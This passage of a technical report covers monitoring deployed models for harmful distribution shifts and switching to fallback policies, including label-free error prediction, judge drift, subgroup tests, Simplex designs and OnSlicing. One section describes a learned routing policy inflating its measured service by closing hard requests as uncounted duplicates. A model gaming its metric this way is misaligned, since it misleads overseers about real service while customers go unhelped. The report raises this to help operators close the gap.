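A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) avoid this wait by training a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each case. They use labelled data to choose a cutoff for the predicted error, so that most cases above it do have large errors. After release, they track the share of cases above the cutoff and subtract the rate of false flags found in the labelled data.

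The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, on average, flagged cases with small errors do not become more common after release. A change in the mix of requests can violate this assumption. If the kind of request that gets flagged becomes twice as common, flagged requests from satisfied customers also become twice as common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their data.

On synthetic shifts in four datasets, this method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that averages the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. A harder test used income predictors trained on census data from one US state in 2014 and applied to other states and years. This method caught 48% of harmful shifts, with 2% of its alarms false, while the simpler one caught 1%. The shift began at observation 3,300, and this method raised its alarm at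 observation 3,727 on average.

The method missed about half of the harmful shifts between states, and the guarantee does not limit how many it can miss. At the desk where 100 hard requests an hour look simple to the classifier, an error predictor trained on the old records would make the same mistake, so the alarm would not go off.

Other substitutes for outcomes can even improve as outcomes get worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined language models whose accuracy fell during long conversations. As accuracy fell, the models' replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so scores for stability and coherence did not fall. None of the detectors passed the study's tests for early warning.

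### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use predictions without having to trust them. At each step the monitor has a few requests with known outcomes and many without, and it estimates the error rate as

w × (average predicted error on unlabelled requests) + average of (true error − w × predicted error) on labelled requests

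The second part corrects any bias in the predictions. The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on them, and the monitor may adjust it using past data. The estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are, so the false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas still holds. Good predictions reduce the estimate's variance and lead to an earlier alarm, but poor ones can delay it, because using them widens the range of possible values and therefore the margin of error.

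The method needs at least one true label at every step, and the labelled requests must be a random sample of all arriving requests. In the experiments, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Step at which true error passed the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising increasingly noisy images | 600 | About 800 | About 760 |
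| Answering questions that became harder | 280 | About 530 | About 500 |

A method that used no labels never raised the alarm in the image test. On the question task, the alarm came at about step 450 when a more accurate model supplied the predictions. These gains are modest. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a 5% limit would lengthen all the delays.

The desk could expect a similar benefit. When 40% of requests are hard, request type and choice of handler explain about 31% of the variation in satisfaction. Predictions based on those two facts could therefore cut the number of labels needed by at most about a third.

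### Errors in measured service

All of these tests assume that the labels are accurate and typical. The simplest problem is that labels arrive late. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test accepts outcomes that arrive in delayed batches, but its alarm is delayed by the same amount. To keep early replies from skewing the figure, the desk can count every request exactly three days after it closes. If the satisfaction rate fell to 0.85, the desk would then fall 3,600 satisfied customers short in the three days before the monitor received the first relevant outcome.

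Some dissatisfied customers leave without answering a survey, so the replies can overstate satisfaction. Suppose 2% of satisfied customers return the survey but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do. When the true satisfaction rate is 0.90, the survey shows 0.947, and after a fall to 0.85 it still shows 0.919. A test against the 0.90 floor will not detect the fall. A test against the survey's past level would detect it after about 430 replies, but only if the change in demand did not also change who replies. Language-model routers that learn from sparse feedback have the same weakness.

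Calling a random sample of customers is more reliable, although some will not answer. If the desk reaches 90% of the sample and 90% of those are satisfied, the true service level is between 81% and 91%. The desk should treat that range as the result, since it doesn't know whether the customers it couldn't reach were satisfied.

A system can also change measured service by influencing which cases are counted. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the refusal policy and the user feedback loop among the parts of a deployed system that can drift. Suppose the support desk's policy can close requests as duplicates, and closed requests are not counted. When 40% of requests are hard, the desk satisfies 850 customers out of 1,000. If the policy closes 100 of the hard requests that the cheap handler would have taken, it removes about 40 satisfied and 60 dissatisfied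 customers from the count. Measured service rises from 0.85 to exactly 0.90 (810 out of 900), although nobody has received better help.

Training that rewards measured service will favour such closures if they cost less than upgrades, even if nobody intended it. The IRS's Level of Service left out callers who got an automated response, so a similar measurement gap can exist without any learning. The operator can close this gap by selecting the sample when requests arrive, before the policy acts, and keeping every selected request in the denominator whatever happens to it.

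### When the judge changes

An operator short of human labels may use a language model to judge every answer, but the judge's provider can update it without notice. A drop in scores may then mean worse service or a stricter judge. Li distinguishes the two using a fixed set of old answers that people have already scored. The judge keeps rescoring them, and a second betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes in the service can't alter these answers, so an alarm from this test probably means the judge has changed. Li attributes the service alarm to the judge if the second test's alarm comes before it or within a set period after it.

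In the main experiment, the method detected a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The fixed set can show that the judge has changed, but it cannot show whether an unchanged judge misjudges new kinds of request that are not in the set.

### Small groups and partial faults

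A fall confined to one group barely changes the overall figure. Suppose 5% of the desk's customers write in a second language, and their satisfaction drops from 90% to 80%. Overall satisfaction then drops from 90% to 89.5%. With 20 labels an hour, the best test on the overall rate would take more than six weeks to detect this. A test on the group alone gets one label an hour, but it needs only about 67 labels, which take about three days to collect.

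To watch several groups at once, the operator divides α among them. With ten groups, the threshold rises from 20 to 200, and the detection delay grows from three days to five. When quality fell mildly in one topic in an experiment by Li, separate tests by topic detected the drop, but a pooled test never did, even with the judge scoring 30% of answers. The operator can shorten the delay by collecting more labels from small groups, as long as it samples at random within each group.

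Faults in computing equipment can give worse service to groups of users that nobody thought to name. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model began to be misrouted on 5 August 2025 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers caused more of them to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16%.

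Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes kept the model from considering the most likely next word. Anthropic fixed the three faults in stages and marked the problem resolved on 17 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' experiences varied widely because once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve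 users.

Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were. If their success rate had dropped from 90% to 70%, detecting the fault from the overall success rate would have taken more than 200,000 labelled requests at first, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about 570 in the worst hour. Testing only the requests sent to the wrong servers would have taken about 20. This is a strong reason to break results down by server and software version as well as by customer.

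Drops in quality remained hard to detect even with continuous evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced new complaints to three changes in the company's coding tool, one of which reduced the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. Each change affected different users at different times, and the company's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

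### When the multiplier hides a shift

A desk that keeps updating λ has the opposite problem, because its service figure can stay at the floor while conditions get worse. After the share of hard requests doubles to 40%, the hourly update restores average service to 0.90, so a monitor that tests the average correctly detects no lasting fall. But the share of all requests going to the full handler has risen from 12% to 34%, so the desk now runs out of places at about 1,470 requests an hour instead of 4,170.

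The operator therefore needs to watch λ and cost as well. The table assumes accurate measurements and an hourly update with η = 30.

| Change | Average service | λ | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Around 8, peaks below 10 | 1.48 |
| 40% of requests are hard | 0.90 | Around 8, peaks near 13 | 2.36 |
| An upgrade costs 6 more instead of 4 | 0.90 after a short dip | Around 12 | 1.72 |
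| 5,000 requests an hour | 0.89 | Rises without limit | 1.40 |

No single figure is enough to detect every problem. Under the harder mix, the usual level of λ barely changes, but the cost rises by more than half. Under the heavy load, λ keeps rising, but the cost per request falls because the full handler can take only a tenth of the requests.

The operator calculates λ and the service rate from the same outcomes, so poor labels make both unreliable. At 5,000 requests an hour with 2% labelled, the true shortfall raises λ by 0.3 an hour, but chance moves it by about 0.9 an hour in either direction. It would take about a day and a half to distinguish the rise from chance, whereas the operator could see immediately that the full handler had no free places.

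A betting test on arrivals is also fast, because the desk recognises hard requests before anyone handles them. Such a test of the claim that at most 20% of requests are hard would detect a rise to 40% after about 29 requests, or two minutes. It cannot show whether the shift is harmful, and it would miss a decline in the full handler's success rate, so it can only supplement the test on outcomes.

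Continued updating also complicates the service test. At the usual mix, the desk spends two hours in every five at 0.84. With every outcome available, even the CUSUM test with a threshold of 175,200 would raise the alarm within the first of those hours, although the desk was meeting its floor over the full cycle. The test therefore has to use the same averaging period as the floor. For a weekly floor, the operator can bet once on each completed five-hour cycle, but the alarm then cannot come before the end of a cycle.

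## Switching to a fallback before the floor is lost

An alarm shows that service has fallen but doesn't restore it, and retraining and testing a new policy can take days. The operator can keep a fallback policy ready to use in the meantime. The support desk's fallback sends every hard request to the full handler and every simple one to the cheap handler. At the usual mix of requests, it satisfies 94% of customers and costs 1.80 per request, against 1.48 for the released policy. The desk would not want to run it every day at that cost, so the operator has to decide when to switch.

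### One day at the support desk

Suppose the floor applies to each day separately. The desk is open for ten hours a day and receives 10,000 requests, so at most 1,000 customers may end the day dissatisfied. One day, 40% of the requests are hard from morning until closing. With this mix, the released 60% policy leaves 15% of customers dissatisfied, and the fallback leaves 7% dissatisfied.

The simplest rule is to switch at the 1,000th failure, which the desk reaches at request 6,667. The fallback then fails another 233 of the remaining 3,333 customers, so the success rate for the day is 0.877.

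The alternative is to switch on a forecast. After each request, the desk calculates

failures so far + failures expected if the fallback handles the rest of the day

and switches when the total reaches 1,000. At request 3,750 there have been about 562 failures, and the fallback would add about 438 over the remaining 6,250 requests. The desk switches and ends the day at 0.90.

| Rule | Request at which the desk switches | Service over the day | Cost per request |
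|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | – | 0.85 | 1.96 |
| Wait for 1,000 failures | 6,667 | 0.877 | 2.17 |
| Switch on the forecast | 3,750 | 0.90 | 2.36 |
| Switch on the forecast, with a margin | About 3,320 | 0.903 | 2.39 |
| Use the fallback all day | 0 | 0.93 | 2.60 |

The forecast rule costs 2.36 per request, the same as the cheapest single policy that meets the floor at this mix. At the usual mix it adds little cost, because the released policy stays close to the floor and the desk would typically switch only for the last few hundred requests, if at all.

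Without a margin, the rule meets the floor only on average. The number of failures after the switch typically varies by chance by about 20 either way, so roughly half of such days would end slightly below 0.90. In the fourth row, the forecast includes a margin of 1.645 times that typical error, which gives the desk a 95% chance of meeting the floor once it has switched.

The forecast also has to use the fallback's failure rate for that day's mix of requests. If the desk used the rate at the usual mix, 6%, it would switch at request 4,444 and end the day with a service level of 0.894. The result would be worse if the desk learned each outcome three hours after the request and assumed that outstanding requests were failing at the old rate of 10%. It would then switch at request 5,625 and end at 0.885.

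### The last point at which the fallback can help

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. A verified controller stands by to replace one that performs better but cannot be verified. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the verified controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

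With 750 failures at request 5,000, the desk's day is still admissible but no longer recoverable, because the fallback would add 350 failures and bring the total to 1,100. A rule based only on whether the floor is already broken would treat this day the same as one that is still recoverable.

The switch must also come early enough to allow for the time between checks. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one step. If the desk checks its forecast only once an hour, it has to switch at request 3,000, when the forecast is 940, because by the next check the forecast would be 1,020.

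### OnSlicing and the learned forecast

The desk can forecast the fallback's failures with one multiplication. In a mobile network, the same forecast depends on traffic, radio conditions and the load on several kinds of equipment. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) trains a neural network to make this forecast.

Their system divides a network into slices. Each slice reserves a share of capacity for one service and has its own agreed performance level. A learned policy adjusts each slice's radio bandwidth, transport bandwidth and computing power every 15 minutes, with the goal of using as little of each as possible. The fallback is a set of rules. To build it, the researchers tested many allocations at each traffic level and kept the one that performed adequately and used the fewest resources.

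For each 15-minute period, a slice's cost is the fraction by which it misses its required performance. A video slice that needs 30 frames a second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. Average cost over a day must not exceed 5%, so the 96 periods together may add up to 4.8. The fallback takes over when

cost so far + μ + kσ ≥ 4.8

where μ is the predicted cost of running the fallback for the rest of the day, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and k sets how cautious the system is. The network outputs both μ and σ. Liu and colleagues included σ because a low average forecast can hide a wide range of outcomes, and a switch based on the average alone could then come too late.

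Once the fallback takes over, it runs until the end of the day. Liu and colleagues train the learned policy only on the periods it handled itself, because including the fallback's periods made learning unstable. They fill in the rest of the day with an estimate of the reward the learned policy would have earned. They acknowledge that stopping the learned policy early may slow its progress. Stopping it early also gives it the least practice in the conditions it handles worst.

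Two other parts of the system reduce violations. Before going live, the learned policy learns to copy the fallback, so it starts out performing about as well. While it continues to learn, a Lagrange multiplier penalises it for exceeding the cost limit. The comparison below changes only the switching rule and counts a violation when a slice exceeds its daily limit.

| Switching rule during learning | Violations | Average resource use |
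|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.06% | 29.1% |
| Only after the limit is broken | 0.33% | 30.8% |
| No fallback | 2.94% | 29.6% |
| Forecast with large random errors added | 1.03% | 52.9% |

Forecasting removed most of the violations that remained after a reactive switch, without using more resources. With an unreliable forecast, the system had more violations and used more resources than with no forecast. It used about as much capacity as the fallback alone, probably because a single forecast that is too high switches the system to the fallback for the rest of the day.

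After learning, the policy used 20.2% of resources with no violations, compared with 52.2% for the rule-based fallback. This gap explains why an operator would accept the trouble of a learned policy. But the testbed had three smartphones running three applications in a shielded cage, and the researchers compressed each 15-minute period into five seconds. They also show a case in which video performance dropped suddenly in conditions the forecasting network had not seen, the system switched late, and the slice narrowly missed its target.

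Some designs decide when to switch based on uncertainty about the learned policy instead of a forecast of cost. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity distribution, hands control to a conventional optimiser when the learned policy's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. It collects test states in which the learned policy did worse than a reference policy, and sets the threshold low enough that a chosen share of them would trigger the fallback. If the share is 95%, the learned policy still handles one in twenty of these bad states, and the share may be different for kinds of demand that the test states did not include.

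### Later systems that check each action

Once OnSlicing switches to its fallback, it stops using the learned policy for the rest of the day. More recent systems intervene in individual actions and then let the policy continue.

Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili (2026), in *SlicePlanner*, check each change to a network's settings both before and after making it:

1. When a slice's performance drops, a model predicts the effect of each available setting on every slice, with a cautious lower estimate for speed and a cautious upper estimate for delay.
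2. The system discards any setting that might break a slice's limits or that contradicts rules drawn from past records. A language model then chooses from the ranked list of what is left.
3. The system applies the setting, waits for the network to settle (ten seconds in the physical test), and compares performance with the earlier level.
4. It keeps the change only if performance improved and no other slice suffered. Otherwise it restores the old setting.

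If no setting passes the second step, the system changes nothing and records an unresolved problem. It also tracks how often new measurements contradict its rules. When at least 30% of recent measurements do, it treats this as a change in conditions and rebuilds the rules.

In simulations with 26 users, Al-Chaab and colleagues raised demand to 2.5 times its normal level for a tenth of the run. The table shows the share of latency violations.

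| Method | Broadband slice | Low-latency slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | 38.2% | 41.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| SlicePlanner without the check afterwards | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The check afterwards removed about 40% of the violations that remained without it. SlicePlanner also had the highest total throughput. In a physical test with two devices, it had less packet loss than three simpler planners, but such a small test is weak evidence of how it would perform on a busy network.

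Undoing a change protects against a bad decision, but it doesn't help when the old setting is already failing. If the desk tried a new policy after the mix shifted and then went back to the 60% policy, service would return to 0.85. A short comparison can also lead the desk to undo a good change. Suppose the desk moves from the 60% policy to its fallback, which raises true service from 0.85 to 0.93, and compares 20 known outcomes before the change with 20 after it. In nearly 30% of such comparisons, the second group will look no better than the first.

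A shield checks actions only before they are taken. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes one for robots that cannot observe changes in physical conditions such as friction. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield takes several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. The prediction model is a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and the shield keeps re-estimating the weights from the robot's latest movements, so it adapts without retraining. It also allows a safety margin based on the size of its recent prediction errors. It picks one of the safest actions that pass, or the least dangerous one if none does.

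The theorem for this method bounds the long-run share of steps that break the limit by

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is how often the prediction error may exceed the margin, and ε, between 0 and 1, allows for steps on which the shield does not find a safe action. Kwon and colleagues set δ at 2%. If ε were 0.1, the bound would be about 12%. They point out that guaranteeing an ε of zero would require complete knowledge of how the environment behaves.

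The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks, with gravity, friction and other properties set outside the range used in training. Combining the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions gave a consistently good balance between reward and safety. The full check ran on 7–29% of steps and increased the computing time per episode by 5–45%. The tests varied physical properties, not demand, so they are only indirect evidence about maintaining a service floor.

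Shields suit limits that apply at every moment. No single decision at the support desk breaks the daily floor of 0.90, so a shield would have nothing to block. It would be useful for enforcing the full handler's capacity limit, by stopping the policy from sending it a request when no place is free.

A related approach is to replace a risky action with the nearest acceptable one. In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) predict the delay that each allocation of radio capacity would cause. If the policy's choice would exceed the limit, they substitute the closest allocation that would not. They report up to 93% fewer momentary latency violations than the methods they compared it with. They also object to an earlier design that switches to rules, because its rule-based method has to search through many allocations and is too slow to run in real time. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime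 Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) searches in advance for conditions in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference, and turns them into simple rules for when to apply a small correction, without running a second controller.

### What the fallback can deliver

A switching rule can guarantee only what its fallback can achieve. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, 2026), which covers control tasks, the combined system is certain to reach its goal under the proof's assumptions because the fallback is certain to reach it. The router that guarantees a count of satisfied users similarly relies on a fallback model with a known satisfaction rate on every request.

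The support desk's fallback has no such rate, because it depends on the full handler's capacity. Suppose 2,000 requests an hour arrive and 40% are hard. The fallback would send 800 requests an hour to the full handler, which can take only 500. If the other 300 go to the cheap handler, service is 0.855, barely above the old policy's 0.85. If they wait for a place and give up, service is 0.795, which is worse than under the old policy.

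When 40% of requests are hard, the fallback cannot upgrade all the hard ones above 1,250 requests an hour, and it misses the floor above about 1,470. Above that second rate, switching earlier does not help. At 2,000 an hour, a day of 10,000 requests would have about 1,450 failures even with the fallback running from the first request. A forecast that accounts for the capacity limit would exceed 1,000 failures at the start of the day, and the operator could then look for more capacity. A forecast based on a 7% failure rate would stay below 1,000 until request 3,750, giving no warning before then.

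*OnSlicing* reports a similar limit on a 4G network with little bandwidth, where slices missed their targets 0.66% of the time because the network could not carry peak traffic. On a faster 5G network, they never missed them. In a larger emulation, violations stayed low as users were added, until there were too many for the system to serve. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed the simulated trips that its safety system failed to save. In 30 of them, the fallback had taken over but could not recover, often because of dense traffic. Late or missed detection accounted for 9, so better alarms would have done little for most of these trips.

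An operator should test the fallback under the demand that is likely to trigger it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) recommends drills and simulations before a fallback goes into use. Its fallback for a power shortage rotates cuts between areas, caps them to keep them fair, and exempts clinics. The desk's fallback needs a similar rule for who goes without, because 300 hard requests an hour cannot get a place. Taking requests in order of arrival would favour people who call just as places become free, whatever their need.

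### When to return to the learned policy

OnSlicing returns to the learned policy at the start of the next day, whether or not the problem is over. This limits the system to one switch a day. If 40% of the desk's requests stay hard for a month, the 60% policy runs each day until request 3,750, and the fallback runs after that. The desk meets its floor every day at the lowest possible cost. But each day, people with hard requests have a 70% chance of being satisfied if they call in the morning and a 90% chance if they call in the afternoon.

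To return to the learned policy sooner or later than that, the operator needs to know how it would perform now. Good service under the fallback doesn't show this, because the fallback delivers 0.93 at the harder mix, where the 60% policy would still deliver 0.85. The operator also can't estimate the learned policy's service by reweighting the fallback's records, because the fallback never sends hard requests to the cheap handler.

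The desk can get some of the evidence from arrivals. If the share of hard requests is back to 20% and the full handler has free places, the original cause is probably gone. The desk can also keep sending 5% of requests, chosen at random, to the learned policy. This lowers the overall service level by only 0.004 at the harder mix. It yields 500 outcomes over a ten-hour day, which is enough to distinguish a service level of 0.85 from one of 0.90.

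The learned policy may also need to change before it returns. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), an unsafe action by the neural controller triggers the switch and becomes an example for retraining the controller. OnSlicing also keeps data from the periods when the learned policy was in control, but it has no equivalent of the extra training example taken at the switch.

### Avoiding repeated switching

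Suppose the desk switches to the fallback at request 3,750, and the mix returns to normal at request 6,000. By then 720 requests have failed, and using the fallback for the rest would add 240, for a forecast of 960, which is 40 below the limit. At this mix, the learned policy fails four more customers per hundred than the fallback, so it could handle 1,000 of the remaining requests and save 320 in costs.

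If the desk used the same limit of 1,000 in both directions, it would soon start switching back and forth between the learned policy and the fallback. Once the forecast was back at the limit, each satisfied customer would lower it by 0.06 and each failure would raise it by 0.94. The learned policy would regain control whenever the forecast fell below 1,000, and its next failure, on average about ten requests later, would usually return control to the fallback. Such frequent switching is harmless if it takes no time or effort, but it causes trouble if staff have to move or equipment has to settle.

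One remedy is to return to the learned policy only at a stricter limit than the one that triggered the switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) applies this to physical controllers, which regain control only when the system is well inside the region that the trusted controller can handle. If the desk returned only when the forecast was below 970, it would go back to the learned policy at request 6,000 and to the fallback at about 7,000. It would then stay on the fallback on about 49 of every 50 such days.

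Another option is to wait before handing back control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the trusted controller so that the system is stable before the switch. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) instead requires the measured risk to stay acceptable for a set number of consecutive seconds, and proves that this wait preserves its guarantee of reaching the goal.

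The wait has to be longer than the delay in the measurements. Suppose the desk learns outcomes after three hours and uses the fallback whenever the latest measured service is below 0.90. After each switch, results from before the switch keep arriving for three hours. At the harder mix, the desk would alternate between three hours of the 60% policy and three hours of the fallback, and average service would be 0.89 for as long as the mix lasted.

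Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, produced an oscillation of this kind on a 5G test system with a simulated radio link. One program gave more capacity to a slice that needed short delays. Another saved energy by cutting capacity that looked unused, which lengthened the delays again. Each program worked well alone. They added an arbiter that rejects a change if it would break a fixed limit, if it is too small to matter, or if the same setting changed too recently. They prove that the system settles when the required wait between changes to a setting is longer than the delay before a change shows up in the measurements.

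With the arbiter, the swings in capacity shrank from 8.4 resource blocks (out of 51 in the cell) to 0.4, and the other slice lost almost no throughput, but the protected slice met its delay target no more often than before. Waiting stops the oscillation but cannot fix a shortfall in service. If the desk kept the fallback running for at least four hours each time, average service would rise only to 0.896, because the 60% policy would still fail whenever it returned. The forecast rule avoids this by counting failures over the whole day instead of using the latest reading.

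### What to do with λ while the fallback runs

If the learned policy takes a multiplier λ as input, the operator also has to decide what to do with λ while the fallback is in charge. The dual update works because λ affects service, which it doesn't do during the fallback, so continuing to update it then is another form of windup.

Suppose the desk updates λ hourly with η = 30, and λ is 9 when the fallback takes over for a ten-hour day in which 40% of requests are hard. Service that day is 0.93, so λ falls by 0.9 an hour and reaches zero by the end of the day. When the learned policy returns the next morning, it upgrades nobody for two hours. Service in those two hours is 0.73, which leaves the desk 340 satisfied customers short of the floor.

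If the fallback is overloaded, the error is in the opposite direction. λ rises for as long as the overload lasts, so the learned policy uses more resources than it needs when it resumes control, as it does after any surge.

Freezing λ at the moment of the switch prevents both errors, but the frozen value may be a poor one to resume from. If the operator switched because λ had climbed to 50 without improving service, the policy would resume with λ at 50. If λ was 7.3 at the switch, the policy would make no upgrades for its first hour back.

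Control engineers have a better method for controllers that take turns. The inactive controller keeps adjusting its accumulated term to match the action in use, so that nothing jumps when it takes over. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) notes that with a good scheme of this kind, limits on how often the system may switch are usually unnecessary. For the desk, this would mean holding λ just above 8 while the fallback is active, where the learned policy starts to upgrade every hard request, as the fallback does. The policy would then take over with full upgrades, and the ordinary update would reduce them if service was above the floor. The paper deals with industrial control loops, so applying the method to a Lagrange multiplier is an extrapolation.

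Holding λ fixed during the fallback, at any value, also leaves that period's shortfalls and surpluses out of λ's record. The operator therefore needs a separate count of failures for the period that the floor covers. The forecast rule already keeps one. A virtual queue needs more care because it uses one number as both the record and the price. The operator can let the queue keep counting real outcomes and give the policy a separate starting price when it returns.
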